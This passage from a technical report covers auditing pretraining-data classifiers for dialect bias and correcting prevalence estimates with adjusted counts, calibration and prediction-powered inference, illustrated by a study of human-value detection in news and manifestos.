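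AAL documents that the classifier misses are harder to audit. Suppose a corpus of 100 million documents contains 100,000 in AAL, and the classifier flags 23,000 of them and leaves 77,000 among the general pages. The 333 labels from general pages would include at least one of these missed documents less than a quarter of the time. When they include none, the audit measures errors only on the AAL that the classifier flags, where the error rate may be very different from the rate on the AAL it misses.

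If the sample does include one missed document, that document represents about 294,000 others, far more than all the AAL that the classifier flagged. Suppose the filter errs on 40 per cent of the flagged AAL. The estimated AAL error rate then rises to 96 per cent if the filter also errs on the missed document, and falls to 3 per cent if it doesn't. An auditor runs only one audit, whereas weighting makes the estimated numbers of AAL documents and of errors correct on average over many.

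A better design adds strata between "flagged as AAL" and "everything else". The auditor could oversample pages with moderate dialect scores, or pages from forums and local sites where AAL speakers are known to write. Missed AAL documents in these strata would carry much smaller weights. The auditor should also report the error rate for recognised AAL separately, because this is often the only figure the sample can support.

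### Matching on topic and length

Even a well-designed stratified audit can't show whether dialect causes a filter's errors, because AAL pages may also differ from other pages in subject, length and genre. Matching compares AAL pages with other pages that are similar in these respects.

Suppose a filter keeps 10 per cent of song lyrics and 50 per cent of articles, whatever their dialect. If lyrics make up 60 per cent of the AAL pages but only 5 per cent of the pages in White Mainstream English (WME), and the rest are articles, the filter keeps 26 per cent of the AAL pages and 48 per cent of the WME pages. The 22-point gap disappears when the auditor compares lyrics with lyrics and articles with articles.

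Matching can be difficult. In *Data Caricatures*, the WME texts were about 50 per cent longer on average than the AAL texts, despite an attempt to match their lengths. Matching on several features at once leaves fewer comparable pages, and the result applies only to pages that have a counterpart.

Matching also changes what the audit measures, from how much of each group's writing the filter removes to whether dialect itself affects removal. In the example, dialect has no effect of its own, but the filter still removes far more of what AAL speakers wrote. An auditor who reported only the matched comparison would hide that loss. The raw gap shows it, but an auditor who reported nothing else would wrongly attribute it to dialect.

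### The same text in two dialects

A paired test controls for topic and genre by using two versions of one text. If the versions mean the same thing and the filter is supposed to assess only content, at least one decision is wrong whenever it keeps one version and rejects the other. Auditors have to check that the meaning is unchanged, but they don't have to grade the text's quality.

Pairs also need fewer texts. Suppose a filter rejects 40 per cent of the AAL versions and 30 per cent of the WME versions. With unrelated texts, an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap takes about 353 in each dialect. Now suppose the filter rejects only the AAL version in 12 per cent of pairs and only the WME version in 2 per cent. The required number of pairs is

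(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 + 0.02 − 0.10²) / 0.10² ≈ 102.

A test of a slant classifier should vary both dialect and opinion. For example, the auditor would write a complaint about the council and a compliment to it, each in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, for four versions in total. If only the dialect varied, a classifier that labelled everything neutral would pass.

The main weakness of paired tests is that someone has to create the second version. A program or language model may put more AAL features into a sentence than speakers do, or use them where no speaker would, so the filter may be reacting to unnatural text. Rewriting can also change a text's length, clarity or tone. Starting from texts by AAL speakers and rewriting them in WME keeps the AAL version natural, but the rewriting may improve the argument as well as change the grammar.

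Controls such as the random typing errors in Kim and colleagues' study can separate some of these effects. An auditor could also have the same language model paraphrase each WME text while keeping it in WME. If the paraphrase changes the score as much as the AAL version does, the gap comes from rewriting rather than dialect. AAL speakers should check that the AAL versions sound natural and keep the meaning.

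A paired test measures the effect of dialect on the texts the auditor chose, which may not resemble the AAL in a pretraining corpus. The test can show that a filter penalises the dialect, but correcting the corpus's measured composition requires error rates estimated from documents in that corpus.

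## Formulas for correcting prevalence estimates

An auditor can use labels for a sample of documents to correct the classifier's count. If the sample is large and drawn at random from the corpus, each formula below recovers the prevalence for the whole corpus. But some of the formulas preserve or enlarge false differences between communities.

### The adjusted count

The adjusted count reverses the earlier formula for the measured share m. With a prevalence π, a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f,

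m = tπ + f(1 − π) = f + (t − f)π.

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by t − f gives

π = (m − f) / (t − f).

The classifier would flag a share f of the documents if none of them had the property and a share t if all of them did. The formula gives the distance from f to m as a fraction of the distance from f to t.

The formula comes from disease screening, where t and f describe a medical test. It is usually named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), though Ge and colleagues cite a version from 1970. In *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, Rogan and Gladen called the share of positive tests a bad estimate of prevalence. Forman (2005) brought the formula to machine learning in *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification*, and researchers now use it to count documents. For example, Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich (2026) use it in *AuAu* to estimate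 how often 17 language models give authoritarian answers.

The adjusted count assumes that the classifier has the same error rates on the corpus as on the labelled documents. The formula fails when t equals f, because the measured share is then the same whatever the prevalence. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore requires t to be larger than f. Edwards and colleagues point out that the formula also works when t is smaller than f, since a classifier that is wrong more often than chance still provides information.

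### Correcting the two communities

The earlier example has 90,000 documents from community A and 10,000 from community B. In each community, 5 per cent of documents are partisan, but the measured share is 5.9 per cent for A and 15.4 per cent for B. The classifier's true positive rate is 80 per cent for both, while its false positive rate is 2 per cent for A and 12 per cent for B.

Suppose the auditor calculates one pair of error rates for the whole corpus. The classifier wrongly flags 2,850 of the 95,000 nonpartisan documents, so the pooled false positive rate is 3 per cent. The adjusted counts are

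corpus: (6.85% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 5.0%

community A: (5.9% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 3.8%

community B: (15.4% − 3%) / (80% − 3%) = 16.1%.

The corpus total is now right, but the false gap between the communities has grown from 9.5 to 12.3 points. The pooled rate is too high for A and too low for B. Subtracting the same rate from both leaves the gap unchanged, and dividing by 0.77 then enlarges it. An auditor who checked only the total would think the correction had worked.

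With separate rates for each community, the gap disappears:

community A: (5.9% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) = 5.0%

community B: (15.4% − 12%) / (80% − 12%) = 5.0%.

In general, applying pooled rates t and f to a group whose own rates are t_g and f_g produces an error of

[π_g(t_g − t) + (1 − π_g)(f_g − f)] / (t − f).

A weaker classifier has a smaller t − f, which makes the error larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an extreme case, in which one language model graded two others' answers to biology questions. The grader's t − f was 0.38 for the first model's answers and only 0.09 for the second's. The second model was 4.8 points more accurate, but the adjusted count with shared error rates put it 33.0 points behind (95 per cent interval 19.4 to 49.3). Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the resulting interval was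 more than 100 points wide.

Fiedler recommends comparing t − f between groups before sharing rates. A clear difference is a strong warning against sharing, but the lack of one doesn't make sharing safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in t − f included zero, yet shared rates produced a significant gap of 8.9 points between two models whose accuracy was almost equal. Two groups can also have the same t − f but different error rates, such as a t of 80 per cent and an f of 2 per cent in one, and 90 and 12 per cent in the other. Comparing t and f separately is safer.

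### Calibrated probabilities

If the classifier gives each document a score between 0 and 1, the auditor can use labelled documents to calibrate the scores, so that about 30 per cent of the documents with a calibrated score of 0.3 have the property. The prevalence estimate is then the average calibrated score,

π = (1/N) Σ c(s_i),

where s_i is the score of document *i*, c is the function that calibrates it, and N is the number of documents.

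This method assumes that documents with the same score are equally likely to have the property in every group. If that is false, the method typically understates differences between groups. In Yeste and Rosso's example, if party manifestos express a value more often than news does for reasons the classifier cannot detect from a single sentence, the average is too low for manifestos and too high for news.

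Calibration by predicted class does the same with yes-or-no labels. The auditor needs the measured share m, the precision a, and the share b of unflagged documents that have the property:

π = m × a + (1 − m) × b.

In community A, the classifier flags 5.9% of documents. Of the flagged documents, 67.8% are partisan, as are 1.06% of the unflagged ones, so the estimated prevalence is 5.9% × 67.8% + 94.1% × 1.06% = 5.0%. In community B, only 26.0% of flagged documents are partisan, so A's figures would be badly wrong there.

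Meertens and colleagues report that calibration by predicted class always has a smaller average squared error than the adjusted count when the labelled documents are a random sample of the corpus. But calibration becomes biased when the prevalence changes. Suppose the partisan share of A's documents rises to 10 per cent in a new crawl, while the classifier's error rates stay the same. The measured share becomes 9.8 per cent. The adjusted count correctly gives (9.8 − 2)/78 = 10 per cent, but calibration with the old labels gives 7.6 per cent. Adding more labels from the old crawl would not correct this bias, because precision depends on how common the property is.

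The adjusted count suits a new corpus if the error rates are likely to have stayed the same. Meertens and colleagues consider this reasonable when the category shapes the data, as when a writer's feelings determine the choice of words. When annotators instead base the label on the text alone, calibrated probabilities can give better estimates of the proportions than corrected counts, as they did in work by Card and Smith that Yeste and Rosso cite. Slant labels fit both descriptions, since a writer's politics shape the text and an annotator judges the result. With a weak classifier, a rare property and only 50 labels, Meertens and colleagues found calibration more accurate however much the prevalence had changed, because the adjusted count was very unstable.

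### Prediction-powered inference for each group

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the measured share without estimating t or f. The auditor draws a random sample from the group, has people label it, and adds the classifier's mean error to the group's measured share:

π_g = m_g + (1/n_g) Σ (y_i − ŷ_i).

Here n_g is the number of labelled documents, y_i is 1 if annotators say that document *i* has the property and 0 otherwise, and ŷ_i is the classifier's output, coded the same way. A random sample of 400 documents from community B would contain about 46 false flags and 4 misses. The mean error is then (4 − 46)/400 = −10.5 points, which gives an estimate of 15.4 − 10.5 = 4.9 per cent.

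PPI also needs labels from each group. The next table shows the results of applying pooled corrections to both communities.

| | Community A | Community B | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| True prevalence | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Measured share | 5.9% | 15.4% | 6.85% |
| Adjusted count, pooled rates | 3.8% | 16.1% | 5.0% |
| Calibration by predicted class, pooled | 4.5% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| PPI, pooled mean error | 4.1% | 13.6% | 5.0% |

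Pooled calibration reduces the false gap here, but it would also reduce a real one. With enough labels from each community, all three methods estimate 5 per cent for both communities.

With few labels, PPI can be less precise than ignoring the classifier and using the labels alone, because a poor classifier adds noise. A tuned version called PPI++ reduces this problem by giving the classifier a weight λ:

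π_g = ȳ + λ(m_g − m_lab),

where ȳ is the share of labelled documents with the property and m_lab is the share of them that the classifier flags. A weight of 0 uses only the labels, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that the best weight is

λ = N/(N + n) × π(1 − π)(t − f) / (m(1 − m)),

where N is the number of documents that only the classifier has labelled and n is the number that people have labelled. The auditor has to estimate this weight from the labelled sample.

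Suppose the 100,000 documents are a sample from a much larger corpus, and annotators label another 400 random documents from each community. The table gives the standard error of each method in percentage points.

| | Community A | Community B |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Adjusted count, separate rates | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| PPI | 0.85 | 1.72 |
| PPI++ | 0.76 | 1.00 |

In community B, the adjusted count is less than half as precise as an estimate from the labels alone, and even PPI++ gains little from the classifier. The best PPI++ weight for the classifier is only 0.24 in B, compared with 0.66 in A.

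Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI is always at least as precise as the adjusted count. They also prove that PPI++ does at least as well as PPI and, for yes-or-no labels, is equivalent to calibration by predicted class. In their simulations, when the classifier had a true positive rate of 60 per cent and a false positive rate of 40 per cent, the adjusted count's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++. They also estimated how often people preferred one chatbot's answers to another's, using 40 to 50 human votes for each pair. The 90 per cent intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide for the adjusted count and 27 to 30 for PPI++.

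### Stratified samples and known probabilities

Stratified PPI applies the correction within each stratum *h* and weights the results by the stratum's share w_h of the corpus:

π = Σ w_h [ȳ_h + λ_h(m_h − m_lab,h)].

Each stratum can have its own λ, so the estimate can rely more on the classifier where it works well. Fisch and colleagues prove that in large samples stratified PPI is at least as precise as PPI++ when the number of labels in each stratum is proportional to its size. In the two-community example with 800 labels, stratification only reduces the standard error for the whole corpus from 0.58 to 0.55 points. It is more useful for studying B. Splitting the labels equally, with 400 for each community, raises the corpus's standard error to 0.69 points but gives B five times as many labels as proportional sampling would.

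The auditor must also use weights when calculating error rates from an oversampled audit. Suppose annotators label 200 flagged and 200 unflagged documents from community B, and about 52 of the flagged documents and 2 of the unflagged ones are partisan. Without weights, the true positive rate appears to be 52/54 = 96 per cent and the false positive rate 148/346 = 43 per cent, and the adjusted count gives a prevalence of about −50 per cent. Weighting the two strata by their size brings the rates back to about 80 and 12 per cent. Calibration by predicted class avoids the problem because each of its two inputs is estimated within a single stratum.

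PPI and its stratified version remain valid even if the classifier is badly biased. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, give a general formula that shows why. It replaces each document's label with

ŷ_i + (R_i / p_i)(y_i − ŷ_i),

where p_i is the probability that the auditor selects document *i* for labelling, and R_i is 1 if the auditor does select it and 0 otherwise. Take a harmless document that the classifier wrongly flags and that has a 1 in 50 chance of selection. In 49 of 50 possible samples its value is 1, which is the classifier's mistake. In the remaining sample its value is 1 + 50 × (0 − 1) = −49. The average over all 50 samples is 0, the correct label, and it would be correct whatever the classifier had answered.

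The auditor must know each p_i, and none of them can be zero. Egami and colleagues note that this rules out correcting a corpus whose documents were unavailable during labelling. The auditor can get ŷ_i from a model trained on the human labels, as long as document i was not in its training data.

PPI also needs accurate human labels. If annotators mistake 5 per cent of B's nonpartisan documents for partisan ones, PPI will estimate a prevalence of about 9.75 per cent instead of the true 5 per cent, and more labels from the same annotators will narrow the confidence interval around the wrong figure.

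### Uncertainty in the corrected estimate

A corrected estimate is uncertain because both the corpus sample and the labelled sample could have turned out differently. For the adjusted count, Edwards and colleagues give the variance as

[m(1 − m)/N + t(1 − t)π²/n₁ + f(1 − f)(1 − π)²/n₀] / (t − f)²,

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of labelled documents with and without the property. Classifying millions more documents shrinks only the first term. For a rare property, the last term usually dominates.

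One example is an HIV survey of pregnant women in East Africa, in which 12 of 225 rapid tests, or 5.3 per cent, were positive. A separate study had found one false positive among 32 women without HIV. The adjusted prevalence is 2.4 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about −5 to 10 per cent. About four-fifths of the variance comes from uncertainty in the false-positive rate, which was estimated from those 32 women.

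The bootstrap accounts for both sources of uncertainty and works for all the methods above. The auditor redraws the corpus sample and the labelled sample at random, with replacement, and recalculates the error rates, the calibration and the final estimate each time. Each redrawn labelled sample has to keep the original number of documents from each stratum. Yeste and Rosso redraw whole documents, because sentences in the same document tend to be alike. An auditor of web pages could redraw whole websites for the same reason. When comparing two groups that share a labelled sample, the auditor should use the same redrawn labels for both.

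Einwiller and colleagues redrew their annotated data in this way, and their results show how wide the intervals can be. They estimate that 52.1 per cent of EuroLLM's open-ended answers to psychological questionnaires were authoritarian, with an interval from 33 to 100 per cent. When models instead chose from fixed answers, so that no classifier was needed, most intervals were less than 10 points wide. The interval for open-ended answers may be wide partly because three models acted as the classifier and an answer counted as authoritarian only if all three agreed. This strict rule tends to lower the true positive rate, which makes t − f small.

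Estimates for rare properties are often negative. Suppose a classifier labels 2.17 per cent of a corpus right-leaning, as in Dolma 3, and its actual false positive rate is 1 per cent. If the auditor estimates that rate from 100 neutral pages, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the classifier will falsely flag three or more of them, making the adjusted count negative. There is about a 37 per cent chance that it will flag none, and the auditor will subtract nothing. PPI can also give a negative estimate, but calibration by predicted class can't, because it averages shares that are never below zero.

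Replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average upward, because it removes errors in only one direction. In a simulation by Ge and colleagues with samples of ten people and a true prevalence of 10 per cent, the estimates averaged 13.7 per cent after this change. An auditor who plans to average or subtract estimates should therefore keep the negative values.

Bayesian methods can rule out impossible values from the start. *A Bayesian Approach for Accurate Classification-Based Aggregates* (2019) tested this on the total turnover of web shops, which made up 7.5 per cent of the businesses in its data. With 50 labels, a Bayesian method that limited the error rates to possible values had considerably less error than one that didn't. With 2,000 labels, the two methods did equally well.

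### Groups without labels

If a group has no labels, Edwards and colleagues suggest repeating the adjusted count over a range of plausible error rates. The table shows the results for community B, whose measured share is 15.4 per cent.

| False positive rate | Prevalence if t = 70% | Prevalence if t = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19.7% | 15.2% |
| 8% | 11.9% | 9.0% |
| 12% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| 15% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
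| 18% | impossible | impossible |

As in the Dolma 3 calculation, the auditor can discard any false positive rate above the measured share, because it is impossible. The remaining range is still too wide to give a useful estimate for B, but it shows that B is more partisan than A only if the classifier wrongly flags fewer than about 12 per cent of B's nonpartisan documents. B's false positive rate affects the corpus total much less, because B wrote only a tenth of the documents. If A's prevalence is 5 per cent, the possible values in the table put the total between 4.6 and 6.5 per cent.

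## A test of the corrections on text labelled for human values

Yeste and Rosso tried most of these corrections on documents that experts had already labelled, so they could check each estimate against the reference labels. Their classifier detects human values, such as security, achievement or caring for others, in news articles and party manifestos. They measured how often each value appears in the whole corpus and how much more often it appears in some groups of documents than in others. An auditor measures the same two things for political slant in a pretraining corpus.

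### The documents and the scoring

The documents come from a dataset described in *ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026). It contains 2,354 news articles and 294 manifesto excerpts in nine languages. Experts labelled the 74,231 sentences for 19 values defined by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For example, a sentence saying that underwater noise harms marine animals expresses the value of protecting nature. About half of the sentences express no value. The rarest value, humility, appears in 0.2 per cent of sentences, and the most common, the security of society, appears in 8.6 per cent.

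Yeste and Rosso worked with English translations. They trained the classifier on about 60 per cent of the sentences and used 523 separate validation documents to choose cutoffs and estimate error rates. They tested every method on the remaining 14,569 sentences, from 466 news articles and 56 manifestos.

The classifier averages the probabilities from three models based on DeBERTa, a small language model. One reads only the sentence, another also gets scores for categories of words, and the third also reads the two preceding sentences. With the usual cutoff of 0.5, the classifier's F1 score averages 0.28 across the 19 values. That is low, but it equals the best result from English translations in the competition that Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues organised around this dataset (*Overview of Touché 2024*, 2024).

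To score totals, Yeste and Rosso counted "value mentions", each of which is one value in one sentence. To score contrasts, they compared manifestos with news on each of the 19 values, and did the same for each of the 36 pairs of languages, which gives 684 language contrasts. They then fitted a line to the estimated contrasts against the reference ones. A slope of 1 means the estimates are the right size on average, while a slope of 0.6 means a true difference of 10 points typically appears as 6. They also calculated the mean error of the contrasts, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in the slope.

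### The cutoff changes the count

Changing only the cutoff that turns the classifier's probabilities into labels moved the total from far too low to far too high.

| Cutoff | Average F1 | Value mentions, compared with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every value | 0.284 | 39% too few |
| One cutoff that maximises F1 | 0.335 | 28% too many |
| A cutoff for each value that maximises its F1 | 0.338 | 30% too many |
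| A cutoff for each value that matches the annotators' rate | 0.336 | 1% too many |

Maximising F1 leads to overcounting because of how the score works. It equals

F1 = 2 × correct labels / (labels given by the classifier + labels given by the annotators).

If the classifier labels one more sentence, which has a probability *p* of expressing the value, the numerator of the F1 fraction rises by 2*p* on average and the denominator by 1. The score therefore improves whenever *p* is more than half the current F1. With an F1 of 0.335, labelling any sentence with a probability above about 0.17 raises the score, even though most of those labels will be wrong. A developer who chooses a cutoff by F1 therefore gets a higher score but a less accurate count of the sentences that express the value.

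The matched cutoffs avoid this. If annotators found a value in 5 per cent of the validation sentences, the matched cutoff makes the classifier label 5 per cent of them too. It then makes as many false labels as misses, and the two cancel out in the total. The cutoff stays fixed for new text, so a document that expresses the value more often can still get more labels. In a typical trial, fifty labelled documents were enough to bring the total to within 4.4 per cent.

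This success is partly due to an easy test, because the validation and test documents came from the same collection. If Yeste and Rosso had ignored the classifier and used each value's share of the validation sentences, their estimates would have been off by an average of 0.27 percentage points per value, compared with 0.21 for the matched counts. The matched cutoffs did much worse on single languages, where the total was off by 16.5 per cent on average and by as much as 45 per cent.

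### Correct totals and wrong contrasts

The next table compares the main methods on contrasts, with mean errors in percentage points. The reference labels showed 126 statistically significant language contrasts, and the last column gives the share of these that each method also found significant, with the same sign.

| Method | Genre: slope | Genre: mean error | Languages: slope | Languages: mean error | Clear language differences found |
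|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count, cutoff of 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 1.45 | 42% |
| Count, matched cutoffs | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 49% |
| Calibrated probabilities, pooled | 0.66 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 1.41 | 58% |
| Adjusted count, pooled rates | 2.56 | 3.69 | 1.60 | 3.02 | 37% |
| Adjusted count, separate rates | 0.97 | 1.71 | 1.27 | 3.43 | 10% |
| Each group's labels alone | | 0.98 | | 1.34 | 74% |
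| PPI for each group | | 0.76 | | 0.94 | 86% |
| Calibration for each group | | 0.74 | | 0.90 | 86% |

(The last three rows have no slopes because those estimates rely on labels from other documents than the reference, which would make the slopes look too low.)

Pooled calibration got the corpus total exactly right but shrank both kinds of contrast. Nine of the 19 genre contrasts were significant in the reference labels. Eight of these were also significant under pooled calibration, but so were five of the other ten. Seven of the nine were significant in the matched counts.

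Pooled adjusted counts erred in the opposite direction, inflating the genre contrasts 2.6- to 3.9-fold across four versions of the method, even though the corpus total stayed within 4 per cent of the right figure. This happened because error rates differ between genres. In the earlier example of Universalism: concern, the value that covers equality and justice, the false positive rate was 8.1 per cent in manifestos and 2.8 per cent in news, and the true positive rate was 55 per cent in manifestos and 41 per cent in news.

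Suppose this value appears in 14 per cent of manifesto sentences and 4 per cent of news sentences, which is close to the true difference of 10.2 points. With those error rates, the measured shares are

manifestos: 55% × 14% + 8.1% × 86% = 14.7%

news: 41% × 4% + 2.8% × 96% = 4.3%.

The plain count gives a contrast of 10.4 points, which is almost right because the extra false labels in manifestos offset the usual shrinkage. The pooled adjusted count corrects only for the shrinkage. It divides the contrast by the pooled t − f (about 0.42 here), which gives about 25 points. Yeste and Rosso, who estimated the error rates from the validation documents, got 30.4 points.

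The same thing happened across the 19 values. The more a value was concentrated in manifestos, the more often the classifier labelled it there by mistake (a rank correlation of 0.78). This is why the plain counts with matched cutoffs had a slope of 0.96 for genre. Between languages the errors did not cancel, and the same counts understated the contrasts by about 40 per cent. An auditor without reference labels could not tell which case applied.

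Some of the labels counted as false in manifestos may be correct. The experts who settled disagreements usually kept only the dominant value in each sentence. If manifesto sentences more often appeal to several values, the classifier may be detecting values that the reference labels omit.

### Labels from each group

Using separate error rates for each group removed the average bias in the genre contrasts, as the formulas predict, but made individual estimates very noisy. Each language had between 951 and 2,326 validation sentences. If a value appears in 2 per cent of 1,000 sentences, the true positive rate is estimated from 20 sentences, and an estimate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about 21 points. The adjusted count with separate rates detected none of the nine clear genre differences.

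With the same labelled documents, PPI and separate calibration each found 86 per cent of the clear language differences, compared with 49 per cent for the matched counts. Both reduced the average error in a language's total from 16.5 to about 4 per cent. The labels alone, with no classifier, found 74 per cent of the differences. Neither method helped for genre, where the plain counts were already accurate.

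These results used about 58 labelled documents per language. The advantage depends on that number:

- With about 22 documents per language, or 200 in all, PPI was as accurate as the matched counts over all language contrasts and found more of the clear ones (60 per cent against 51).
- With about 6 per language, PPI did worse than the counts.

Yeste and Rosso suggest another correction for studies with so few labels. They measured the slope on the validation documents and divided each test contrast by it, which raised the slope for languages from 0.58 to 0.90. The mean error for the clear differences fell from 2.25 to 1.83 points, but the error over all contrasts rose from 1.29 to 1.54, because the division also enlarges noise. The slope has to come from the same kind of comparison as the contrasts being corrected, because when they divided the genre contrasts by the slope for languages, the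 result was about 50 per cent too large.

The 86 per cent figure probably overstates what PPI would achieve elsewhere, because a separate team labelled each language. The teams found a value in 30 per cent of French sentences and 86 per cent of Hebrew ones. Some of that gap may come from the texts, but some must reflect the teams' habits, which PPI reproduces because it relies on each group's labels. Agreement between annotators also varied, with Krippendorff's alpha (a measure like kappa) ranging from 0.34 for German to 0.68 for Greek. Yeste and Rosso reached the same conclusions when they compared each value's share of all value mentions, which removes differences in how readily a team found any value at all, but not differences in how the teams understood particular values. The genre comparison is safer, because comparing manifestos only with news in the same language gives almost the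 same answer.

### Labels from language models

Yeste and Rosso also counted the labels that the small model Gemma-2-9B produced. When prompted with labelled examples, the model overcounted value mentions by 86 per cent. Adding a first step that decided whether a sentence expressed any value reduced the excess to 61 per cent. When fine-tuned on the training labels, the model undercounted value mentions by 54 per cent. The adjusted count brought the fine-tuned model's total within 10 per cent of the annotators', but no correction made its contrasts as accurate as those from the DeBERTa classifier's plain counts.

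Larger models did not clearly do better in a companion study, *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* Yeste and Rosso (2026) prompted three models with 12 to 123 billion parameters, without labelled examples. The best average F1 was 0.241, against 0.314 for a DeBERTa model trained on the task. The prompted models date from 2024 and 2025, however, and current ones are much stronger. The study also reported only F1 scores, which, as the cutoffs show, are a poor guide to counts.

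A test with newer models suggests that pooled error rates are still a problem. *"You" Is Not Toxic* reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly flagged 12 per cent of harmless news comments without the word "you" as toxic, but 51 per cent of those with four or more. Replies deep in a thread address other people more often. By Haiku's labels, toxicity therefore rose by 0.93 percentage points with each level of reply, while by crowdworkers' labels it fell by 0.12. The adjusted count, which applies one pair of error rates to all comments, more than doubled the false rise, to 2.02 points. Limiting the model to the same number of flags as the crowdworkers didn't remove the rise either.

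The test is relevant to pretraining data because the 1.25 million comments are ordinary web text. Matched totals and pooled error rates failed on them much as they had on manifestos and news. Randomly chosen human labels corrected the trend, and in simulations about 1,000 of them were enough to rule out Haiku's result. But PPI++ could be overconfident with few labels. For some combinations of labelling model, dataset and statistic, its 95 per cent intervals contained the true value in as few as 55 per cent of simulated audits, because small random samples often missed the few comments that mattered most.

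### From manifestos to pretraining corpora

The exact figures from the values study are unlikely to hold for a pretraining corpus. To save the experts' time, Scharfbillig and colleagues had team leaders pick articles that seemed "value-laden" and remove duplicates, symbols and web addresses. They warn that the articles don't represent news in general. Values are much rarer in ordinary web text. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities*, Borenstein, Arora and colleagues (2024) ran a similar classifier over posts from 11,616 Reddit forums. They tested it by having annotators rank posts by relevance to a value, rather than label random posts, because so few random posts would express any value. The classifier's rankings had a correlation of 0.51 with the annotators' rankings. That shows some ability to find relevant posts, but it doesn't give the error rates needed to correct a forum's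 average.

The classifier could greatly overcount a value just because the value is rare. If Universalism: concern appeared in 0.5 per cent of web sentences and the classifier had the same error rates as on news, it would flag 3 per cent of web sentences, six times the true share.

The error rates would probably change as well. Kiesel and colleagues ran the best system from their 2023 competition, without retraining it, on the 2024 data, which consisted of news and manifestos. Its F1 score was 0.20, compared with 0.56 on the short arguments in the earlier data. They conclude that value detectors are "not yet robust across all text genres".

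The study is weak evidence about dialect because the English text for eight of the nine languages came from DeepL or Google Translate, whose output is generally standard English. The test therefore contained little of the unfamiliar spelling and grammar that cause errors on African American Language (AAL), and Yeste and Rosso did not compare varieties of English. Error rates could differ more between dialects than between translated languages, which would make pooled corrections worse.

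They also knew the genre and language of every document. An auditor studying AAL has to infer the dialect, which adds the grouping errors described earlier.

The figure of about 20 labelled documents per group can also mislead, because the annotators labelled each sentence separately, and 22 documents contained about 630 sentences. An auditor who gives each web page a single label for slant would get only 22 labels from 22 pages. Labelling 630 pages would provide as many labelled examples as Yeste and Rosso had, and probably more information, since sentences from one document tend to be alike. The usual dialect classifier has a precision of about 42 per cent on C4, so the auditor would have to read about 1,500 flagged pages to find 630 AAL pages.
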